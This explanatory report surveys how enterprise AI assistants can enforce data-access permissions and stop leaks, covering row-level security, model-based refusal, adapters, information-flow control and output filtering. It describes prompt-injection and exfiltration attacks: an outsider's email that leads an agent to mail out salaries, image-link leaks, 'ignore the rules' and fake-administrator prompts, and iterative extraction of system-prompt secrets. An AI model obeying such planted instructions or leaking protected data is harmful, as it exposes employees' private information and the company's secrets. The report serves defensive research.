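A correct query can return a misleading result when some rows are hidden from the user. If Ana can see only her own salary and asks for the company average, the database averages that one row, and the assistant may present her salary as the company's average. The assistant needs to state that the result covers only the records she can read, or refuse to calculate company-wide figures from a partial table.

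Row-level security can also protect document search. Zhong and colleagues used PostgreSQL's version on a table of embeddings as their example of filtering after the search. It kept forbidden passages out but was slow when users could read only a small part of the collection.

### When the permissions are too wide

Even if all of these checks work, the assistant can still tell Ana about the redundancy memo, because it is in a folder open to all staff. Setting permissions too widely, as the manager did there, is called oversharing.

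Bodea and colleagues describe several causes. Companies often manage access to shared drives by hand, which makes mistakes more likely than in a database with well-defined rules. In many organisations, employees may be able to open every stored document. People also put personal details in files without realising that a chatbot will later search them.

It is unclear how common oversharing is. Bodea and colleagues give no figures, and they found that researchers had paid much less attention to exposure inside an organisation than to removing personal details from documents. Without a reliable average to plan with, a company has to examine its own files.

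Even rare mistakes in file permissions can matter when a chatbot searches everything a user may read. Suppose employees ask 2,000 questions a day, and each answer draws on five passages. If one in 10,000 of the passages they may read comes from an overshared file, and these passages are as likely to be retrieved as any others, the chatbot will use one of them a day on average.

Reviewing every permission would take too long, but the company can look for the worst cases first. Before launch, a tester with an ordinary analyst's rights could ask the chatbot about salaries, redundancies and passwords. Software could list files marked confidential but open to all staff, since one of those two settings is probably wrong. After launch, the company can check records of what the chatbot retrieves for further cases.

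The company could also start by indexing only folders whose owners have checked them. This gives it time to check the rest, but anyone who browses to an unindexed file can still open it. Bodea and colleagues list automatic removal of personal details among the remedies. This protects people named in overshared files, but if the company removes salaries from its only index, Ben can't search for them either.

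Correcting the permission on the original file fixes the problem for both the chatbot and people who browse the folder. Someone who knows the file usually has to make the correction, because software can't determine from an access list whether a manager meant to share a memo with everyone.

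## Can the model itself be relied on to enforce permissions?

One reason to involve the model in access control is that it can recognise a document's subject by reading it, whereas an access list can't show that a redundancy memo is in the wrong folder. Many real policies depend on meaning. For example, a company may want contractors to know a project's schedule but not its price, when one report contains both.

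The other reason is that models learn information in training. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on its own files, including payroll. The salaries may then be stored in the model's weights (its learned parameters), and a filter on search results can't keep them from Ana.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

The simplest design puts the user's role and the access rules in the system prompt and tells the model to refuse forbidden requests. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on models that turn questions into SQL queries. They took two public collections of databases and questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to a few harmless tables and columns. They compared three designs:

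- **Prompting.** One model reads the question and the policy, then writes a query or refuses.
- **Separate verifier.** One model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model checks the query against it.
- **Fine-tuning.** A model trained on about equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests does the whole job.

The refusal F1 score combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. A perfect score is 1. The verifier in this table is GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model:

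| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompting | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini with verifier | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, prompting | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B with verifier | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The verifier helped both models, but the benefit depended on which model did the checking. Mistral-7B scored only 0.66 on Spider when it checked its own queries, while a program that refused everything would score 0.67 if half the questions were forbidden. Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, but much of the gain disappeared on BIRD's unfamiliar databases and longer policies.

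Even the systems that scored well made many errors. The fine-tuned model let through 7% of the forbidden questions on Spider, and GPT-4o-mini with the verifier let through 14%. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but still produced the forbidden query.

Longer policies made every design less reliable. On BIRD, the verifier's score fell from 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. Under the long policies it still refused 97% of forbidden questions, but nearly half of its refusals were wrong. Klisura and colleagues report that the verifier's "leakage" rose from 5.5% to 33%. This may mean that 33% of the questions it allowed should have been refused. It can't mean that the verifier allowed 33% of forbidden questions, because it allowed under 3% of them.

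The researchers worked out the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each question required with those the role could see. A database can enforce the same rules itself through row-level security and column permissions, however long the policy is. The experiment therefore shows how well models imitate a check that code already does, when the policy is precise enough for code.

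### ARBITER: a model as the access check

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, describe a system for policies written in ordinary language. An administrator describes each role in a few sentences, and can change it by editing the text. A question passes through five stages:

1. A language model reads the role descriptions and judges whether someone in the user's role may ask the question.
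2. The software adds the role to the search query, so that the search favours suitable documents.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A smaller model checks that the retrieved documents support the answer.
5. The first model judges whether the user's role may see the answer.

Lorenzo and colleagues had no real company data they could share, so they used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not about healing spells. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. With the best of four models, Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER made the right decision 85% of the time. An ordinary filter that compared the user's role with labels on the documents was right 91% of the time.

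A 15% error rate means 150 mistakes in 1,000 requests, but a leak and an unnecessary refusal have very different consequences. ARBITER's precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91 allow an estimate of each. For 1,000 requests with the same mix as the test, the numbers would be roughly:

| | ARBITER | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests answered (of 671) | 60 | 13 |
| Permitted requests refused (of 329) | 91 | 81 |

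ARBITER leaked more than four times as often, which the six-point gap in accuracy doesn't show. But in most companies, far fewer than two-thirds of requests would be forbidden. If only 50 in 1,000 were, ARBITER would answer four or five of them and refuse about 260 of the 950 permitted requests. With that many refusals, employees would probably stop using the assistant long before anyone noticed the leaks.

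The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the ordinary filter. Some of the filter's errors occurred because the search missed relevant documents, and others because the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. A model that wasn't trained on a company's salary files couldn't make the second kind of error about salaries. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that ARBITER's errors could rule it out where a company needs absolute guarantees. They didn't measure how much its extra stages slow its answers.

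### Training the model to state its authorisation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write down its authorisation decision before it answers. The software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to documents and tools. If Ana asks about salaries, the model should produce three statements:

1. The request needs the label "payroll".
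2. The user has the label "analyst".
3. The labels don't match.

The model then refuses. Its training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none. Because the model outputs its decision first, that decision can influence every word of the answer that follows.

When users had the right permissions, the trained models were usually less accurate than models with plain fine-tuning. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 10.3, depending on the model and task. Using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, Li and colleagues also tested hand-written attack prompts, persuasive rewordings by another model, and automatically refined attacks. Users with the wrong labels got a forbidden answer at most 0.27% of the time on any of the three models. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B,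 was weaker against users with no labels, answering 6.5% of their questions without any attack and up to 9.1% with one.

To test whether the model's stated reasoning affected its answer, the researchers inserted false statements into the reasoning. When they made an authorised request look unauthorised at any stage, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. The answer therefore depends on the written decision, so reading that decision helps in checking the model's behaviour. An attacker would try to cause the opposite error, a false "match" that leads the model to give a forbidden answer.

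Li and colleagues argue that external filters are too rigid and that the model needs to understand authorisation itself. But the third statement in their chain only checks that the user's labels include every label the request needs, which code can do without error. The company's software already has the labels for the user, documents and tools. A model is needed only to work out which label applies to a free-form question, so their design could let code make the decision.

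### PERMIT: changing the model's internal numbers

Sometimes a user is allowed to see only part of a document. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the whole document and changes the model's internal numbers, or hidden states, so that the answer contains only the permitted parts.

They first compared hidden states for the same question with and without a permission rule in the prompt. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and adjusts each hidden state *h* along them:

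*h*′ = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*), where *z* = *Rh* and *z*′ = *Wz* + *b*

- *R* extracts the part of the hidden state that varies with permissions, giving a short list of numbers *z*.
- *W* and *b* are learned separately for each permission level. They turn *z* into *z*′, which should produce an answer suitable for that level.
- *R*ᵀ converts the change back to the full hidden state, and α controls its strength. At about 0.5 it worked best, while stronger changes also suppressed permitted information.

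The original model's weights stay the same. Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on simulated medical-system records, with four roles and four levels of access for each. In their results, F1 measures how accurately the answer gives the permitted information, and leakage is the share of answers that reveal something restricted:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, leakage | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, leakage | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
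|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Policy in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

When users falsely claimed administrator rights or told Llama to ignore the rules, leakage was 14.0% when the policy was in the prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT. A policy in the prompt relies on the model giving the system message priority over the user's, as in an instruction hierarchy. Software applies PERMIT's adjustment, so a user can't switch it off by typing, though an attacker may still find wording that gets around it.

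The access levels in this test specify which data fields a user may see. If the records store a patient's name and phone number in separate fields, ordinary software can remove the forbidden ones before the model reads anything. PERMIT would be more useful for free-text notes that mix permitted and forbidden details, where software can't remove the forbidden details by simply deleting a field.

Software still has to supply PERMIT with the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method and likewise assumes that nobody can impersonate a user or tamper with the policies. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access control.

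### Secrets in the weights

According to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), when a company fine-tunes one model on files with different access lists, only people who may read all the sensitive training files should have access to the model. If Ben may read the payroll files and Ana may not, only Ben could use a model trained on them. A model for both of them could be trained only on files that both may read.

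In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to serve both kinds of user with a single model. They trained it to answer questions about restricted knowledge only when the system prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens. They used preference training similar to SecAlign's. When the key is present, the preferred response is a full answer and the rejected one is a refusal. The two are swapped when the key is absent.

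On models from 2023 and 2024, SudoLM made the right choice between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time for medical questions, and 94.8–98.1% of the time for facts about invented authors. The researchers also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time. But guessing a key was never realistic, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible keys. An attacker would do better to steal the key or get the model to answer without it, since the restricted knowledge stays in the weights with or without the key.

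Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against a version of SudoLM. But their version used permission labels in the prompt instead of a secret key, so the result doesn't measure how well the original resists attack.

A safer approach is to keep restricted knowledge in separate files. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train one adapter for each security domain, a group of records that require the same permissions. When Ana signs in, software outside the model looks up her domains and loads only the adapters she may use. The payroll adapter isn't loaded, so no wording of her question can extract its contents, just as she couldn't extract a salary file that was kept out of the prompt.

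The isolation holds only if developers train each adapter on the right files and keep restricted data out of everything shared between users. Withholding an adapter also doesn't remove knowledge that is already in the original model. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of the questions on hazardous subjects correctly before any fine-tuning. The method is better suited to data such as a company's unpublished salaries, which probably weren't in the original model's training data.

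### Several groups, and lost access

Ben works in payroll but may also read the finance department's files. Jayaraman and colleagues give three ways to serve someone like him:

- **Activate** loads the adapters for his domains.
- **Merge** combines their weights into one adapter.
- **Union** trains a separate adapter on the data from both domains together.

Union avoids combining weights after training, but *n* domains have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains. The company needs only the combinations that employees actually have. Merging needs fewer training runs, though adapters trained separately can interfere with each other.

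Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested whether a more sophisticated way of averaging adapters reduces this interference, and found no consistent gain. Their test could hardly have shown one, because both methods scored only about 0.5% on factual questions with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, leaving little useful knowledge to preserve. The researchers describe their system as a way to combine adapters and don't claim strict isolation.

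*AC-LoRA* keeps the adapters' weights separate. It selects adapters that the user may access and that suit the question, then combines their responses, weighted by each adapter's relevance. For knowledge that many groups could share, *DOMBA* (2024) trains two models on files from different access levels and combines their word probabilities so that each result stays close to the lower of the two. A secret that only one model has learned should therefore be unlikely to appear, while both models can still contribute ordinary knowledge of how the company works.

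When Ben leaves payroll, the software can stop loading the payroll adapter from his next request, without any retraining. Changing a *file's* permissions is harder. If the company restricts a report after an adapter has been trained on it, developers have to retrain that adapter and rebuild every merged or union adapter that includes it. With document search, changing the access list is enough.

Other designs also make it harder to change users' access. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so replacing a stolen key requires retraining the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains one adapter for all of an organisation's roles, but leaves open how to add or change a role afterwards. Chain-of-Authorization reads Ben's labels from the prompt, so software can remove one immediately, but a new kind of label might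 still require more training.

### Code for permissions, models for meaning

Jayaraman and colleagues argue that methods which only make leaks less likely aren't good enough for access control. Their argument is strong when a rule concerns known users and labelled data, because the decision already has a correct answer and a model would add errors. Code gives the same answer every time, users can't change that answer by claiming to be administrators, and developers can test the code against the written policy.

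But code can only enforce distinctions that someone has recorded, so it would let Ana see the redundancy memo. A model given the rule "analysts may not learn about planned redundancies" might withhold it. Even an unreliable check would help here, because without it the assistant would always reveal the memo.

Code and the model can enforce permissions together if the model can only *remove* access. Code first selects the documents, database rows and adapters that Ana may use, and the model then checks them for anything that breaks a rule about meaning. If the model makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, it might fail to withhold the memo, but it can't open the salary file. Klisura and colleagues also favour combining language models with structured enforcement.

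Such a model would still refuse some legitimate requests. If it refused them as often as ARBITER, Ana would lose more than a quarter of the answers she was entitled to. The company could limit the check to a few sensitive subjects and offer her a human review when the model withholds something.

Before anyone asks a question, it could also have the model read files in open folders and flag those that seem to be about salaries or redundancies. The owner of each flagged file would decide whether to restrict it, and code would enforce that decision for every later search. If the model flags a harmless file, the owner has to spend a minute checking it, but Ana can still read it in the meantime.

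## How can a system limit where data goes after the model has read it?

Access control determines whether Ben's assistant may open the salary file, but not what it may do with the salaries afterwards. The assistant may read them because Ben may, but it must not mail them to the outsider. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines cases like this, where an agent may see a value but not send it to a particular recipient. Agents commonly keep profiles, documents and earlier tool results in one shared input, so any later tool call can use data from all of them.

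### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them over to anything derived from it, and checks them before the system acts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces these labels to Dorothy Denning, who published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. A lattice here is an ordered set of labels in which any two combine into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both.

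The simplest secrecy labels are "public" and "secret", and the simplest trust labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer secrecy label that lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. A text is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

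For Ben's assistant, the labels might be:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Salary file | Trusted | Payroll staff |
| Outsider's email | Untrusted | Ben and the outsider |
| Anything made from all three | Untrusted | Ben |

Before each tool call, ordinary software can apply two checks:

1. **Trust:** only trusted data may have influenced a consequential call, such as sending mail.
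2. **Secrecy:** everyone who would receive the data must be on its list of readers.

Suppose the model obeys the outsider's email and tries to send him the salary file. Even if the software doesn't recognise the planted order, the call fails the first check because the model has read an untrusted email, and the second because the outsider isn't on the list.

The secrecy check alone wouldn't stop an injection from making the assistant send Ben's payroll colleagues a file they're already allowed to read. If the assistant had read nothing untrusted, the trust check alone would let it send salaries outside the company. Ben may have asked for that, but the model could also have attached the wrong file.

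The secrecy check also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant answering Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't cleared to see it, has emailed Alex to ask about sales. Once the assistant has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. It could have replied to him if Priya had copied him on her email.

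### FIDES: hiding data until the model needs it

Any part of a model's answer may depend on any part of its input, so the safe rule is to give the answer the combined label of the whole conversation. A simple agent with this rule becomes untrusted when it reads its first email, and can then send nothing for Ben. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, an agent planner from Microsoft, to delay that moment:

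1. A tool returns a result with labels, which can differ between fields. An email's body might be untrusted and its timestamp trusted.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the conversation's, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can use that name in a later tool call. The software fills in the value and checks its label before it makes the call.
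4. To work with the contents, the model can question a quarantined model, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The answer goes into a new variable that keeps the restrictions.
5. The model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance, because the planner chooses each call after it receives the previous result. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, and record that limit in the label. A company could then let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential call, since an attacker controls only one bit of information, while still blocking untrusted free text.

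Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. They compared it with a plain agent and with a planner that hides untrusted values but can never inspect them. The completion rates here are simple averages over the benchmark's four settings:

| Planner | Successful injections, checks off | Successful injections, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
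|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Hidden values, no inspection | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

With the checks on, selectively hiding data recovered some of the lost tasks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better than GPT-4o and widened FIDES's lead over the plain agent from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional, such as those on several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, like Ben's year-end checklist.

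The counts of zero successful attacks depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted successes. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were based on where attacks could appear. A company has to label its data without knowing this. With the checks on, AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes against FIDES. The researchers excluded such cases after inspecting them by hand, because the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text. The test also left out the restricted yes/no answers, so it doesn't show how much they would help.

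FIDES tracks data that the assistant copies or transforms, but not what someone can infer from the assistant's actions. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to send a meeting invitation to every manager who earns above a certain amount. The invitations contain no salaries, but a recipient who knows the rule learns something about their own pay band, and anyone who knows the rule and sees the guest list learns about the other managers' pay. *SPA* addresses this by giving each step in a loop the label of the list that the loop runs through. It also checks labels before it displays anything to the user. Costa and colleagues reject full protection against such inferences (noninterference) as too restrictive.

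Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in May as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support for FIDES to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, but the checks don't yet cover all of the assistant's tools.

### Label creep

Suppose the assistant reads the salary file, a supplier's email and a note from Ben's manager. Only Ben is on all three lists of readers, so the assistant can no longer tell the supplier when a delivery should arrive. This is label creep, in which labels get stricter as data moves through a system until the system can do little useful work.

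Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of agents to see whether better design could prevent the loss of utility. They varied the number of agents, their types and their connections. Some designs lost less utility, but design alone couldn't fully prevent the loss.

Starting a new conversation would clear the labels, but an assistant that keeps notes could then leak secrets. It could save a salary in a note today and read it back tomorrow as harmless text. To prevent this, *Kairos* (2026) merges the labels of everything the assistant has read and attaches them to every place it then writes to.

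Researchers have proposed several ways to keep labels from becoming too strict:

- **Separate branches.** *APPA* (2026) keeps a label for each branch of the agent's work. A branch that reads the salary file needn't restrict another that only arranges a delivery.
- **Smaller inputs.** Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels.
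- **Finer labels.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling web text by the site it came from. It also proposes labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. Such a measure would be more flexible, but errors in it could let data out.
- **Controlled exceptions.** Declassification releases particular secret data, and endorsement lets a system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

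According to *Agent libOS* (2026), declassification rules specify what a system may release, who may release it, where and when. For example, Ben's manager could allow the assistant to send the monthly payroll total, but no individual salaries, to the auditors after the accounts close. The software can't control what the auditors do with the total once they have it.

### FlowSeal: a second model that decides what may leave

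Someone or something has to decide on each exception. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which gives much of that decision to a separate language model call that doesn't see the conversation. FlowSeal is meant to stop people from getting private data out of an agent through ordinary requests, without prompt injection.

Suppose Ana shares a spreadsheet with several guesses at each manager's salary and asks Ben's assistant to delete the wrong ones. The assistant never writes a salary, but the remaining rows reveal the correct ones. Shim and colleagues tested this trick and two others. In one, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In the other, the request arrives by email, but the agent writes the private details somewhere else.

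FlowSeal works as follows:

1. Software registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. As the agent reads data, code notes which of these records it has seen. A summary inherits the restrictions of every record it draws on.
3. Code intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It allows recipients the owner trusts and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. For anyone else, the separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and answers only "safe" or "blocked".
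5. If it blocks the output, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

The researchers compared FlowSeal with a prompt that told the agent to follow a strict procedure for identity checks and consent. They ran 105 scenarios three times each with DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked:

| Test | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked through a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
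| Leaked by deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Leaked through a second channel | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

The agent's own instructions can't switch off FlowSeal's interceptor, but the low leak rates still depend on a checking model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that allowed everything, leakage through the shared document rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything kept leakage at 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes the checker's mistakes, which are mainly failures to catch paraphrased data.

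FlowSeal also withholds data it should release. In tests where the owner would agree to share if asked, only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the prompt-based defences. The agent often failed to ask the owner. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal leaked nothing, compared with 34.7% leakage under another defence, but the test counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared word for word.

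Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests, so Ben's assistant would also need protection like that of FIDES. In FIDES, as Costa and colleagues designed it, ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model.

### Conflux: permission from everyone who influenced an action

FIDES needs someone to write label policies. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use a company's existing permissions instead. Their software records everyone whose text influenced an action *a*. If *D* is that group and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* may perform the action, the rule is:

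allow *a* only if *P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *D*

Suppose the outsider's email leads the assistant to try to change a supplier's bank account number. Ben is allowed to edit supplier records but the outsider isn't, so the software blocks the change. It would also block a change prompted by a genuine email from the supplier, who isn't allowed to edit the company's records either.

Adding a person to *D* can only remove permissions, so the order of tasks matters. If Ben wants the assistant to record a payment and summarise his mail, it should record the payment first. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning tasks this way, or reading untrusted documents in a separate branch.

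They prove that the rule prevents privilege escalation, meaning an action influenced by someone who isn't allowed to perform it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Every action the rule covers goes through the check.
- The records include everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- It checks permissions again when it carries out the action, and carries out exactly the action it approved.
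- The group *D* is known and contains at least one person.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If Ben pastes the outsider's text into a memo and the software records only Ben as the memo's author, the records don't show the outsider's influence. An attacker who controls a mail gateway could influence the assistant by holding back one message, without being recorded as the author of anything.

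The proof wouldn't cover the salary leak, because it leaves out messages. Conflux handles messages with separate checks on who may see the data and whether they have consent. A permitted action can also still have an unsafe recipient or amount, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that their theorem is "not an exfiltration result". Their AgentDojo runs tested only reading, so they don't show how many harmful actions Conflux stops or how many useful tasks it prevents.

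### Restricting the ways out

Even accurate labels can't protect data that leaves through a channel the software doesn't check, such as email. A company can limit the assistant to approved addresses or to the address in the user's request. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the second approach. A model extracts the recipient from the request before the agent reads any outside material, and code blocks mail to anyone else.

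RATION also limits totals, such as the number of emails or the amount of money sent, because individually permitted actions can add up to harm. It compares each task's totals with thresholds based on earlier tasks of the same type. By default, it sets each threshold so that 5% of past harmless runs exceeded it. When the agent crosses a threshold, RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. In Du and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks and was at most 1.4% on the others.

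An address list is easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for the data being sent. A list of all employees would block mail to the outsider, but not a message that gives Ana the salaries. The software also has to check whether the recipient may read the contents.

Data can also leave through the chat window. Some applications load an image as soon as its web address appears in the model's answer. A planted instruction could make the model write the address of an image on the outsider's server, with a salary added to the address. Ben's computer would send the salary to that server when it requested the image, even if Ben clicked nothing. A link can leak data the same way if someone opens it or the application loads a preview.

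The simplest defence is not to load outside images or previews automatically. If the company needs some of them, it can allow only those from a list of approved hosts, which shouldn't include hosts where strangers can read incoming requests. Microsoft suggests treating links to any host not on the list as public channels, so that the ordinary secrecy check applies to them.

Software can also search an address for data from the conversation before opening it, but an attacker may encode the data to avoid a match. A stricter rule would allow only addresses that were public before the conversation began. This would block an address made up to carry Ben's data, though a choice among many existing addresses could still convey a little information.

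For uncertain cases, the software can ask the user. To keep such requests rare, Microsoft recommends asking when an action would show data to someone who couldn't see it before. Its sample policy for a team chat works like this:

1. If the conversation contains nothing untrusted, send the message.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members and compare them with the people who may read the message.
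3. If every member may read it, send it. If not, ask the user and identify the people who would gain access.

With this, the system could ask Ben whether to send the salary file to an outside address that isn't on the file's list of readers, which is more useful than asking "Allow the assistant to send mail?" But the first step relies on the model to act correctly whenever no outsider has influenced it. For salary data, the company might prefer to run the comparison every time.

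### Filtering what the model writes

An output filter looks for protected data in a finished response and blocks the response if it finds any. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared such a filter with other defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an authentication token and a database access ID, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. A second model tried to extract the secrets in rounds of ten attacks, revising its approach after seeing the responses.

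The researchers scored a leak at 0.3 for each complete secret, plus smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and long phrases from the prompt. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. In longer runs, five of the other eight reached a score of 0.9, equal to all three secrets, and three did not:

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
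| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy, stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filter | Not within 500 rounds |
| All of the above combined | Not within 500 rounds |
| All combined except the output filter | Not within 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues report that the filter let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 is probably the number for each of the two configurations that included the filter. They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke.

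The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.1. One complete secret would have scored 0.3, so by this measure the combination kept the attacker from extracting a complete secret in this test, although each method had failed alone.

The filter's perfect score shows that it reliably blocks exact copies of text from the system prompt, but not that no secret got out. The filter blocks responses that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program looks for the same kind of exact match. If the model encoded a secret, paraphrased it or spelled it out one character at a time, the filter could miss it and the scorer would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They did not measure how often the filter blocked harmless responses. The lead authors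 work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its product.

Exact matching works best for access keys and passwords because they are long, distinctive strings that rarely appear by chance. Deep and colleagues still advise keeping them out of prompts and having the software behind a tool use them instead. In another test with no added defence, GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed all three in one response.

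Salaries are much harder to match. The assistant could write £52,000 as "fifty-two thousand", "just over fifty" or "£4,000 more than last year". A filter for the number 52,000 would miss these but might block a harmless message about a £52,000 equipment budget. A second model could look for paraphrases, as FlowSeal's does, but it would also miss some salaries and block some harmless messages.

The filter must also take into account who will receive the response, because Ben's job requires him to see salaries. Removing salaries from every answer would make the assistant useless for payroll. The company could instead filter outgoing mail and use the reader lists to decide which salaries each recipient may see.

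## What do logging and monitoring of data access add?

Suppose every check on outgoing data fails, and the assistant emails the salary file to the outsider while summarising Ben's mail. Ben sees an ordinary summary. Unless the software recorded the assistant's actions, the company may not find out until the salaries turn up elsewhere.

### What to record

A log of the chat wouldn't help, because it contains only Ben's request and the answer. A fuller record of the same minute might look like this:

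| Event | Account used | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ben | "Summarise my new mail" | |
| Read mailbox | Ben | New messages | Five emails, one from an unknown outside sender |
| Search documents | Ben | "latest salary file" | Salary file, labelled "Highly Confidential" |
| Send mail | Ben | Outside address, salary file attached | Sent without approval |
| Answer | Ben | | Summary of five emails |

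The chat log has only the first and last rows, and neither looks wrong.

When Ana asks what the regional managers earn, the chat log shows the figures in the answer but not where they came from. The model might have made them up, or Ana might have pasted them in earlier. A record that lists the passages in the prompt and shows that the search ran under the service account makes the cause clear. It also reveals passages that the model received but didn't quote, which could still influence a later answer.

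The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says the record of a tool call must include the tool, the values passed to it, the result, and whatever later used that result. The last item connects the outsider's email to the outgoing message. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds information-flow labels, any approval, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a text) of each piece of text the agent read. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a particular memo was in the prompt, even if the log holds no copy of the memo.

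Such records take little space. The paper assumes 512 bytes per event for illustration. At that size, a company whose employees ask 2,000 questions a day would store about 10 megabytes a day if each question produced ten events. Full copies of the text would take far more space.

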